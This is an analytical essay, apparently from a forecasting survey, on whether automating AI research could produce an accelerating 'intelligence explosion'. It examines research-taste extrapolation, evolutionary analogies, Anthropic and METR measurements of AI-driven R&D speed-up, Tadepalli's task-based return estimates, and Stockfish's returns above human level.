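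1. Taste follows a lognormal distribution among human researchers. The median researcher has a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.53.
2. AI systems gain a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles. The group estimated this rate from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on a variety of measures.
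3. Combining the two steps makes taste proportional to effective compute raised to the power 0.248.
4. Software efficiency, A, follows the law of motion with a β of 0.315.

If the stock of computers is fixed and only taste improves, research effort rises in proportion to A^0.248, so

(1/A) · dA/dt ∝ A^0.248 · A^(−0.315) = A^(−0.067)

The growth rate falls slightly as software improves. A has to double about four times for taste to double once, and over those four doublings the growth rate drops by 17%, so each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling of taste after full automation took a year, improvements in taste alone would produce a superintelligent researcher after about five years. In the earlier *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, and the same improvement would take two and a half years.

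In the notation of the law of motion, γ is 0.248. This model applies its duplication penalties to coding labour and computing, not to taste, so λ is 1 and r is 1/0.315, or about 3.2. Although r is well above 1, rγ is only 0.79, so progress fades.

These are the median settings, and the group is very unsure of them. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of its simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model. Most of the difference between the old model and the new comes from step 2, the speed at which AI systems acquire taste. The time from automated coding to superintelligence is also very sensitive to that speed, according to the summary. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) avoids the problem by not separating taste from software engineering, so its author regards it as a model of timelines.

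### Continuing the curve above the best human

Steps 1 and 2 both rely on observations from inside the human range, but the model applies them far outside it, where the results depend heavily on the assumed curve. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers one standard deviation above the median produce 1.5 times as much as the median researcher. For each further standard deviation, an exponential curve multiplies output by another 1.5, whereas a straight line adds half the median researcher's output.

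| Standard deviations above the median | Output on the exponential | Output on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 38.4 | 5.5 |

At two standard deviations above the median, the exponential and the line differ by about 12%, which is less than any survey of researchers could detect. At three, they differ by 35%, but only about one person in 740 is that far above the median. At six, which about one person in a billion would reach, the exponential is nearly three times as high as the line.

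The AI Futures values give nearly the same result, since their 1.53 per standard deviation is close to the invented figure. A superintelligent researcher, as the group defines it, is 9.3 standard deviations above the median. The exponential gives it a taste of 51, about 14 times that of the best human. A straight line through the same two human points gives 9.1, about 2.5 times the best human. The reader who summarised the model had no idea whether someone that far above the median would find 50 times better research ideas.

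The shape also determines whether an acceleration can last. On an exponential, γ stays constant because each doubling of effective compute multiplies taste by the same factor, while on a straight line γ keeps falling because each doubling adds the same amount to a growing total. With the group's median values, γ on the line would be about 0.14 at the level of the best human and 0.06 at that of the superintelligent researcher, compared with a β of 0.315. Even if γ began at 0.5, it would fall to β once taste had improved by about 60%, and the acceleration would stop.

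Some evidence favours the exponential within the human range. Shockley's lognormal distribution of output implies exponential returns if ability follows a bell curve. The AI Futures group also used survey answers from 12 people to compare the gain in taste per standard deviation near the top with the gain per standard deviation over the whole distance from median to top. For a population of 1,000 researchers, the ratio was 1.01. An exponential predicts exactly 1, while a straight line between the same endpoints predicts about 0.9 if multipliers are compared and 0.7 if their logarithms are. Twelve people's impressions can hardly settle differences of that size, and the group advises taking them with "a huge grain of salt".

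Above the best human, the standard deviation no longer describes the spread of any population. The model uses it only to convert effective compute into taste, and would give the same answer if it assumed directly that taste rises as the 0.248th power of effective compute. With these values, an AI goes from the level of the median human to that of the best human over about 7.6 doublings of effective compute, a nearly 200-fold increase. Reaching the level of the superintelligent researcher takes another 15 doublings. The forecast therefore extends the trend to about three times the length of the median-to-best range it was drawn from.

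Kokotajlo and Lifland defend the extension by arguing that skill among human researchers shows no sign of levelling off towards the top. They think it would be a coincidence if the ceiling lay exactly at the best person measured so far, and they estimate that skill in choosing experiments, or taste, could improve by a factor of 1,000 or more. The coincidence argument is good, but it supports only the claim that some headroom exists, not an estimate of its size. They suggest that a population a thousand or a million times larger would contain someone with about 10 times the taste of today's best researcher. On the later model's lognormal curve, the gains are smaller. The best of a million researchers is only 1.7 standard deviations above the best of a thousand and has twice the taste, while the best of a billion has 3.4 times the taste of the best of a thousand. The group's full model does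 include a ceiling, which makes taste rise more slowly than an exponential as AI approaches it, so the forecast also depends on where the ceiling is set.

### What the differences between people reflect

Research output, like software quality, has no natural unit. Suppose output measured in papers rises 1.5-fold per standard deviation, but the value of someone's work rises with the square of their paper count. Value then rises 2.25-fold per standard deviation, and at six standard deviations the exponential gives a factor of 130 instead of 11. Research taste avoids part of this problem because it can be measured by how many of a median researcher's experiments one well-chosen experiment is worth. Someone still has to judge that worth, and in the AI Futures surveys, colleagues judged it from memory.

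Their judgement may reflect reputation as well as skill. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described the Matthew effect, in which scientists who are already famous get more credit for the same work, and that credit brings them money, students and more credit. Thijs Bol and colleagues (2018) measured the effect on funding by comparing Dutch researchers who narrowly won an early-career grant with others who narrowly missed it. Over the next eight years the winners received more than twice as much funding, although reviewers had scored the two groups almost equally.

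Recognition seems to distort citations less. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2014) studied papers that biomedical scientists had published before winning a prestigious appointment. After the appointment, those papers gained slightly more citations than similar papers by other scientists, but the effect was short-lived. This is mildly reassuring for *TastyBench*, a proposed test of research taste in language models that ranks research by how quickly papers collect citations, but less so for a survey inside an AI company, where reputation can bring extra computing power.

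A rough calculation shows how large the error could be. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would progress 40% as fast. If the same relationship holds, someone with four times a colleague's computing power and identical taste would progress 1.7 times as fast. If the "best" researchers in the survey had such an advantage and the respondents didn't correct for it, the true difference in taste would be a factor of about 1.9 instead of 3.25. Extrapolating the human spread compounds any error in it. Over two more gaps above the best human, the corrected difference would give a factor of 3.5 instead of 10.6.

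Another problem is that all human researchers share one brain design. They differ in genes, schooling, experience and motivation, but no researcher has ten times as many neurons as another or learns by a different method. Companies improve AI systems by changing their size and learning method. Kokotajlo and Lifland take this as a reason to expect larger gains, because possible humans make up only a tiny region of all possible minds. Their argument is fair as a claim about the ceiling, but it doesn't show that each step of AI improvement will bring the same proportional gain as a step up the human ranking, since the two kinds of step have different causes. The model links them only through the speed at which past AI systems climbed through the human range, and few of those systems were doing research.

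### Whether numbers can replace ability

The estimates so far treat a better researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, which implies that no such number exists for some work.

How many mediocre researchers it takes to match an excellent one depends on whether people can pass partial results to each other. Suppose a problem takes five insights, and in a given year an excellent researcher has a one in two chance of each, while a mediocre one has a one in four chance. If one person must have all five, the excellent researcher succeeds with probability 1/32 and the mediocre one with probability 1/1,024, so it takes 32 mediocre researchers to match one excellent one. If the problem takes ten insights, it takes 1,024. But if others can use each insight once it is written down,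 two mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one at every stage, however many insights the problem takes. And if mediocre researchers are unable to reach one of the insights, no number of them is enough.

Real research contains all these cases. A public chess game in 1999 gives some sense of the mixture. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played against more than 50,000 people who voted on each move with advice from several strong young players. The crowd played far better than its average member could have. Kasparov still won, but he needed 62 moves and a great deal of analysis.

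If harder problems require a single designer to have more insights, a more capable designer becomes more valuable as the technology advances. γ would then rise and offset part of the rising difficulty, and an r based on counting authors or staff would understate what more capable AI researchers could do. But by the same reasoning, a company running millions of copies of a system slightly worse than the best people would gain less than the number of copies suggests, because extra copies don't supply an insight that every copy lacks.

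Tadepalli uses the task-based model to make the second point precise. In the model, adding AI workers raises research output only up to a ceiling, and raising that ceiling requires more capable AI that can perform a larger share of the tasks. Given the degree of substitution between tasks that the model assumes, output can rise at most sixfold if AI can perform half the tasks, and at most about 370-fold if it can perform 90% of them.

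This model splits r into two returns. The first measures how fast research effort increases the number of AI workers that a fixed stock of computers can run, and Tadepalli estimates it at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). The second measures how fast research raises the ceiling, with a central estimate of 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22). The lower return determines the long-run outcome, because a high ceiling doesn't help without enough workers to approach it. On these estimates, the gains from ability are plentiful, and a shortage of workers is more likely to hold back progress. An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations.

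Kokotajlo and Lifland take the same idea to its extreme with an example from chess. The champion Magnus Carlsen, they say, could study for billions of years and still not match the best engines, so the number of Carlsens equal to one engine is infinite. They accept that if AI eventually makes discoveries that people never could, its speed-up over human research also becomes infinite, and they say they aren't sure how to handle this. A power law can't describe such a case, because it assigns a finite number of extra workers to every gain in ability.

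### The step from apes to humans

Evolution is the one case in which the minds themselves improved by a large factor. Yudkowsky argues that it shows no steep rise in difficulty. If each improvement in intelligence had required exponentially more selection than the last, getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*, but it did not.

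The fossil record is roughly consistent with this. *Australopithecus* lived about four million years ago and had a brain of around 450 cubic centimetres. *Homo erectus* appeared about two million years later, with a brain averaging around 900, and *Homo sapiens* somewhat more than 1.5 million years after that, with about 1,350. Each step added about 450 cubic centimetres, and the second took no longer than the first. But the second step was an increase of half rather than a doubling, so the proportional growth rate fell a little. If selection pressure was constant, that fits a β well below 1. Yudkowsky calls the short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and brain volume is only a proxy for intelligence.

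Neuron counts are a better stand-in, and the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel obtained them by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to the number expected for a primate brain of its size. Other mammals follow different scaling rules. A rodent brain with as many neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms, because rodent neurons are larger in species with larger brains. Our ancestors reached roughly three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee has by evolving larger brains that still followed the primate rule.

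This supports Yudkowsky in one respect. If a larger version of an old design was enough to produce human intelligence, evolution didn't need a series of ever harder inventions. But the evidence applies less well to software, because tripling the number of neurons is more like buying more computers than writing better programs, and β in the law of motion describes the difficulty of writing better programs. The comparison also makes the size of the evolutionary gain puzzling, because OpenAI's spending on computing power more than tripled each year in the period that Ho and Whitfill studied, and no single year produced anything like the difference between a chimpanzee and a person.

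The economist Robin Hanson, a critic of Yudkowsky who debated him at length in 2008, attributes most of the result to culture instead. Once our ancestors could reliably copy each other's discoveries, knowledge accumulated over generations, and a modest change in brains had enormous effects. A human without culture would not be much better than other apes at building things. On this account, the jump happened only once, when our ancestors crossed the threshold for cultural learning. AI systems have already learned from humanity's accumulated writing, so they have no similar threshold left to cross.

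Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a different objection in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes that would have made them much better at technology could therefore remain unused for millions of years, until selection began to favour them. The late progress looks easy because these simple changes were still available. AI companies have tried to make useful systems from the start, so Christiano expects them to find such gains as they go, making progress smoother.

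Under both objections, something other than a gentle β could have produced the observed record. If culture made bigger brains more valuable, it also strengthened selection for them, so E in the law of motion was rising. Suppose progress is proportional to selection, and selection was four times as strong in the second step as in the first. If the two steps were equally long, the second was four times as difficult. Nobody has measured how strong the selection was. Yudkowsky can fairly answer that culture needs a brain able to carry it, and that evolution produced such a brain without much delay. This supports the claim that the brain was easy to reach, but it doesn't show how much of human achievement came from the brain.

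The record is also biased because only a species that has completed all the steps can look back at them. Hanson showed in 1998 that if several unlikely steps all have to happen within a limited period, then in the rare cases where they do, each takes about the same time on average, however unlikely it was. Suppose one step normally takes 100 million years and another a billion, and both happen within three million. Each will have taken about a million years on average, so we couldn't tell from the timing that the second was ten times as hard. This result applies best to rare lucky events. Brains grew gradually, through many small changes, so the bias is probably smaller here, but it still makes equal spacing weaker evidence of equal difficulty than it looks.

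The record also stops at human level. Brain volume has not risen noticeably in the last 100,000 years, which could mean that further improvement became too hard. It could equally mean that larger brains became too great a burden on the body, since a human brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy and a larger head makes birth more dangerous. An AI company can keep buying chips and electricity for larger systems well beyond the point where a primate could no longer eat enough to support a larger brain.

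## Estimating returns from the automation of AI research now under way

Because AI now does part of the research at AI companies, forecasters can observe AI designers at work instead of inferring their value from differences between people. The companies can measure how quickly AI takes over tasks their staff used to do and how much faster research then goes. These measurements are mostly useful for estimating γ, the gain from a better designer. They are less useful for estimating β, because research speeds up whenever effort grows faster than difficulty, and the speed alone doesn't show how much either has grown.

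### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic publishes the most detailed measure. As Tadepalli describes it, the company sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. The headline figure is the share of this work that Anthropic's AI, Claude, "leads", which Chan and colleagues cite as rising from 1% to 26%.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it publishes only totals, so outsiders can't see which tasks make up the 26%. The result also depends on when Anthropic measured staff time, because tasks are weighted by that time and staff spend hardly any on a task once AI has taken it over.

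Estimating returns also requires converting the share of tasks that Claude leads into a gain in research output. Suppose Claude does 26% of the work in almost no time and the staff move to the other 74%. If research requires every kind of task in fixed proportions, output rises by a factor of 1/0.74, or 1.35. If more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another, to the degree that Tadepalli's model assumes, output can rise by a factor of at most 2.2. The 26% excludes Claude's help with tasks it doesn't lead.

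OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. But more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. How much time the agents save depends on how long the help takes. If a six-hour task needs half an hour of a researcher's time, the researcher can get through 12 times as many tasks, but only twice as many if it needs three hours.

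Counts of code are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold rise in lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But people still have to review the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review has become the constraint, so research probably gained much less than eightfold.

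### How much faster research goes

The simplest way to measure the speed-up is to ask the researchers. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

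There are good reasons to distrust such answers. In a review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, criticised the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions. People can also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had sped them up by 20%.

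Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR was already examining the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and published its findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on the company's own capability index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain this acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is short of a doubling and so compatible with Anthropic's September report.

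Software progress must have sped up by more than the index did. Indexes of this kind rise roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, and Tadepalli cites an analysis that attributes about half of the past rise to software. If the contribution from computation kept growing at its old pace, the contribution from software had to grow 2.8 times as fast as before for the index to grow 1.9 times as fast. AI's part of that increase alone would make software progress about 2.4 times as fast.

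All these figures are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also thinks that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any normal year look fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the judgement.

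The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone fit a single step up at Mythos, with the rate of improvement otherwise unchanged. A lasting acceleration fits better only when the data include a few unreleased models, which nobody outside Anthropic can test.

Anthropic and its critics also disagree about how much individual productivity speeds up overall progress. When staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take a gain of about 40-fold. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that speeding up each researcher about fivefold would be enough. If the pace rises as a power of productivity, the exponent is 0.19 on Anthropic's estimate and 0.43 on Redwood's. A 1.7-fold contribution from AI would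 then mean that staff had become about 17 times as productive on Anthropic's estimate, or 3.4 times on Redwood's. The polls fall between the two and are too unreliable to settle the question. Forecasters need this exponent because it determines how much a company gains from extra research labour when its stock of computers doesn't grow at the same rate.

### Whether the research is any good

The evidence conflicts on whether the results of automated research are good enough for its speed to matter. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that their automated researchers' best methods outperformed human ideas.

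The difference may be partly due to how people judged success. An author who assesses a whole piece of research asks whether the question was well chosen, whether the experiments answer it and whether the conclusion follows. A contest between methods is judged only by a score. When a computer can calculate that score, agents can make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt had a 1% chance of beating the human ideas, 300 attempts would produce at least one winner about 95% of the time. Research of this kind gains a great deal from abundant AI labour even if the average AI idea is poor.

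The companies' own tests show a similar contrast. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but pass few complex debugging tests. Optimisation problems provide a score after each attempt, whereas someone debugging a training run first has to work out what is wrong.

Some tests measure judgement directly. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for models released in 2025. That is a sign of improving research taste, but a win rate doesn't measure how much a better decision is worth. A system could win 64% of such comparisons by being slightly better at routine choices while missing the rare decision that saves months of work.

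### From task lengths to returns

Tadepalli uses progress of this kind to estimate the two returns in his model, which he calls the capability return and the efficiency return. The capability return applies to the ceiling on research output and depends on the share of tasks that AI can do. The efficiency return applies to the supply of AI workers and depends on how much work a given stock of computers can do. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns exceed 1.

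No public record lists the tasks that AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the share from METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. The frontier horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, against every 196 days over 2019–2025 as a whole. Tadepalli uses the faster rate and gets from it to a return in four steps:

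1. Treat an AI as able to do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer.
2. Estimate how working hours are spread across long tasks. On the central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.
3. Count only the 46% of horizon growth that comes from software, because a software intelligence explosion has to happen without extra computers.
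4. Divide by the growth in research staff, after adjusting for how well one task can substitute for another.

With k for the shape of the distribution in step 2, s for the software share, g_h for horizon growth, σ for substitution between tasks and g_R for growth in staff, the capability return is:

r_C = (k · s · g_h) / ((1 − σ) · g_R) = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Tadepalli's unrounded inputs give 3.45. The efficiency return is simpler, because it needs only the growth in efficiency on a fixed set of tasks, g_ν:

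r_E = g_ν / g_R = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Half the weight in g_ν goes to an estimate that the computation needed to run a system at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year, and the other half goes to three measures of training efficiency. The central estimates of both returns are above 1, but the two exceed 1 together in only 49% of Tadepalli's simulated draws. He warns that this share is not a probability.

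| Input | Central value | Range | Return at each end of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth per year | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | Efficiency: 0.5 to 2.3 |
| Growth in research staff per year | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | Efficiency: 1.4 to 0.8; capability: 4.6 to 2.6 |
| Growth in time horizon per year | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | Capability: 2.8 to 4.2 |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | Capability: 2.3 to 5.3 |
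| Distribution of task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Capability: 1.4 to 4.9 |
| Substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Capability: 1.3 to 7.9 |

Either input to the efficiency return can by itself take that return below 1, but no single input takes the capability return below 1. The efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80% of draws. An explosion occurs in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

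The high capability return is less certain than the table suggests. Tadepalli estimates the distribution of task lengths from 96 tasks, of which only 15 took people longer than four hours and none took longer than 18.5 hours. Research projects that take months are far outside that range. Nobody has measured how easily one task can substitute for another, so Tadepalli uses a value from a model of the whole economy.

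Anthropic's index provides a rough check. If the share of work that Claude doesn't lead fell from 99% to 74% in five months, it shrank at a continuous rate of about 0.7 a year. The time-horizon method implies 2.5 a year. Using 0.7 in the formula and leaving the other inputs unchanged gives a capability return just below 1. The comparison may understate AI's progress, since companies take time to hand over work that their systems can already do, and a few months at the start of the process are a poor guide to the rest. It still shows how much the result depends on the assumption that an AI can do real research tasks as soon as it passes test tasks of the same length.

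The efficiency return has a different weakness, because it includes software gains that depend on using more computation. One of the three training measures separates these from gains that work at any scale. Of a nearly 7,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. If only that part counted, the efficiency return would be about 0.1, and progress with a fixed stock of computers would fade quickly. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because they expected more computers every year. With a fixed stock, they might look for and find other methods. Nobody can tell from the historical record whether they would, because the stock has never been fixed.

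### Exponents that never change

Tadepalli assumes constant elasticities, which means that each doubling of software quality removes the same fraction of the remaining human work and multiplies each computer's output by the same factor, while β and λ stay constant. The assumption also requires task lengths to follow a single power law, however long the tasks become. Tadepalli defines an explosion by what happens as software quality increases without limit, so these exponents have to hold well beyond the range of the data.

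The estimate of running costs that gets half the weight in the efficiency return covers only April 2024 to November 2025, when efficiency doubled fewer than three times. A rise of about 7% in β would also be enough to bring the central return down to the threshold of 1. A change that small would not show up in any of the historical estimates of difficulty, and even much larger changes would be hard to detect.

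### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI now contributes enough to research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. This question is narrower and doesn't require constant exponents. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Past data imply that the index rises by about 4.5 points each time effective compute doubles, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. Research effort must then double each time software efficiency doubles to keep the pace of progress steady. A gain of 4.5 points must therefore at least double research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point.

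The estimated gain in engineers' productivity so far is about 9% per point, compounded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain. This corresponds to a γ of about 0.56 in the law of motion, so if r is 1, rγ is well below the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and productivity at engineering tasks rises more than research effort as a whole. If the true gain were twofold, the gain per point would be about 4%. But the threshold depends on r, and it falls to about 8% with the central estimate of 1.9 for language models. It falls to about 7% if software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one estimate they cite suggests. A gain of 9% per point would exceed either threshold. In a METR note,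 two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say that the most uncertain relationship is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress.

An average since 2025 can also hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The poll figures would fit this. If staff went from 6 to 12 times their unaided productivity between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, and research effort rose in proportion, that step would meet the 15% threshold if the two models were less than about five index points apart. The polls are too weak to establish this. But γ has risen from near zero for GPT-2 to perhaps a half now, so it has not been constant even below human level, and forecasters have little basis for assuming it will become constant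 once AI passes the best researchers.

It could also fall again. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI speeds up one part of research until another part limits overall progress. Suppose a company's computing bill divides equally between two processes and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The bill falls by almost half, so overall efficiency nearly doubles, but making the same process another 100 times cheaper saves hardly anything. AI is likely to help first where results are easy to check. Measured returns would then be high early in a spurt, but they would be weak evidence about the processes that AI has yet to improve.

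### Beyond the tasks that people can do

Time horizons measure progress towards human level and can't extend far beyond it. METR measures the length of a task by timing people who completed it, and Tadepalli drops every task that none of them completed. A problem that no person can solve has no length on this scale, so growth in time horizons can't show how fast AI would learn to solve such problems. Anthropic's index has a similar limit, because it reaches 100% when Claude leads all the work that staff do, whether Claude barely manages the work or does it far better than anyone else.

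While AI is taking over human work, returns may also look higher than they will be afterwards. In Tadepalli's model, as long as there are plenty of AI workers for the tasks AI can do, the remaining human tasks limit progress and the capability return determines its pace. When AI can do almost everything, the number of AI workers becomes the limit and the efficiency return determines the pace instead. Suppose β is 0.5, the capability return is 3.45 and the efficiency return is 0.8, which is well within its interval. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.3 while people are the bottleneck, and by 0.93 once they aren't. Extrapolating from the acceleration during automation would therefore predict an explosion, although progress would soon begin to slow. The exponents stay constant throughout, but the acceleration ends because it came from removing the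 limits of human labour.

The overall pace of progress is better evidence, because a capability index can in principle keep measuring progress above human level, at least until its benchmarks run out of hard questions. But METR measured the pace of a team of people with AI assistants. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A faster pace under those conditions shows that more and cheaper labour of a roughly human kind is valuable, but not what a designer with better ideas than any person's would add.

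The study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues comes closest to addressing that question, since its automated researchers found methods better than the human ideas they competed against. But other people, or the same people with more time, might have found the same methods, so the result does not show that the systems can do research that no human could. The study also makes only one comparison, which is not enough to estimate γ, because an exponent is a slope. To estimate γ above human level, researchers would need to test several systems of increasing ability, all better than the best people at the same research problem and all working with the same computers, and measure how much more each one achieved than the last.

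## Testing the extrapolation in chess and Go

Nobody has run that experiment on AI research, but board games offer a partial test. Chess and Go programs passed the best human players years ago and have kept improving since. The Elo rating measures playing strength on a single scale, from beginners to the strongest programs. A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 64% anywhere on the scale. If improvement gets harder once a system passes human level, the change should be easiest to see in games. Because people designed all of these programs, the evidence bears on the difficulty exponent, β, and not on γ.

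### The returns to research on Stockfish

The chess engine Stockfish, which volunteers develop in public, has the most detailed record. Erdil and colleagues studied its progress from 2013 to 2024. Stockfish was already stronger than any human in 2013, so their estimate of r covers only progress above human level.

They measured research effort, E, as the number of tests completed per day on Fishtest, the project's testing network. When a contributor proposes a change to the code, volunteers' computers play the changed version against the current one, and the project keeps the change if the results are good enough.

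They measured software quality (A) as the saving in computing time at equal strength. An engine that gets more time per move plays better, so a gain in rating can be converted into the speed-up that would have had the same effect. For a gain of ΔE points, the conversion is:

efficiency factor = exp(ΔE / 142.987)

Since 142.987 × ln 2 ≈ 99, every 99 points count as one doubling of efficiency, so a version 300 points stronger counts as about eight times as efficient.

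This gave Erdil and colleagues 255 measurements of A, compared with a single growth rate for each field of machine learning. Effort and efficiency were also much less correlated than in the American productivity data, so they could estimate λ and β separately.

| Exponent | Estimate | Standard error | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 | With constant testing, each doubling of efficiency takes 39% longer than the last |
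| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 | Doubling the number of tests per day raises the pace by 31% |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 | Doubling cumulative testing brings about 0.8 doublings of efficiency, or 82 points |

The estimate of r is only 1.2 standard errors below the threshold of 1, so the data don't exclude a value of 1. If a more efficient engine somehow supplied proportionally more research on itself, the central values imply that each doubling would take 6% longer than the last. Epoch AI regards this as weak evidence against runaway progress, provided AI research resembles work on chess engines.

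Stockfish's r of 0.83 is lower than the 1.4 for computer vision, where systems were mostly below expert level. This is because Stockfish's λ is low, meaning that extra tests add little to the pace of improvement. Its β is lower than the 0.99 reported for vision, although the vision figure mostly reflects the initial beliefs used in the estimate. The exponents therefore don't support the conclusion that returns fall above human level. The order of the two fields also depends on the method. Dividing growth rates gives 2.4 for chess (55% a year for efficiency over 23% for testing) and 1.45 for vision, which would make returns higher in the superhuman field.

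The number of tests is also an imperfect measure of effort. The hypothesis that testing has no effect can be rejected (p = 0.004), but volunteers may test more when promising ideas are around, or try harder when progress stalls. This could bias the result in either direction, and Erdil and colleagues don't correct for it. Confirming a gain half as large also takes about four times as many games. If tests became longer as the remaining gains shrank, true effort grew faster than the number of tests, and the true r is lower than the estimate.

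### What a rating point is worth

The estimate of r depends on how accurately the formula converts points to efficiency. If the true number of doublings is 20% smaller than the formula implies, r is also 20% smaller.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing power to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021, which amounts to five doublings in eight years. The rating gap between the two versions is 631 points in the Stockfish project's own tests, where versions of Stockfish play each other, but 379 on a public list that includes many other engines. The formula converts 631 points into an 83-fold gain in efficiency and 379 points into a 14-fold gain, so the measured 32-fold gain lies between the two estimates.

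Erdil and colleagues seem to have used the project's own ratings. Their growth rate of 55% a year, treated as continuous, equals 79 points a year, the same pace as 631 points in eight years. If they did use those ratings, they counted 6.4 doublings where hippke measured five. Correcting the whole record by the same ratio would raise β from 0.48 to about 0.61 and lower r to about 0.65.

Another error probably works the other way, making the estimate of β too high. The formula gives every rating point the same value, but hippke finds that each doubling of computing power adds fewer points as an engine gets stronger. Suppose a doubling is worth 99 points early in the record and 60 points later, while the engine's yearly gain falls from 80 points to 40. The formula would show the pace of software progress halving, from 0.8 doublings a year to 0.4, when it had actually fallen only to 0.67. Part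 of the apparent rise in difficulty would then come from the rating scale. Nobody has worked out how far the two errors cancel.

Even with a perfect conversion, the result would depend on the level of play at which programs are compared. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes running old and new engines on both old and new hardware, because the comparisons give different answers. On a modern computer, Rebel 6, a leading engine of the mid-1990s, plays at about 2,690 points, a little below the best humans. Stockfish 13 reaches the same strength while examining about 800 times fewer positions. To reach Stockfish's own 3,630 points, Rebel would need another 941. A 200-fold increase in computing power had given it only 274, or 36 per doubling. At that rate, it would need a further increase in computing power of more than 50-million-fold, if it could reach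 that level at all.

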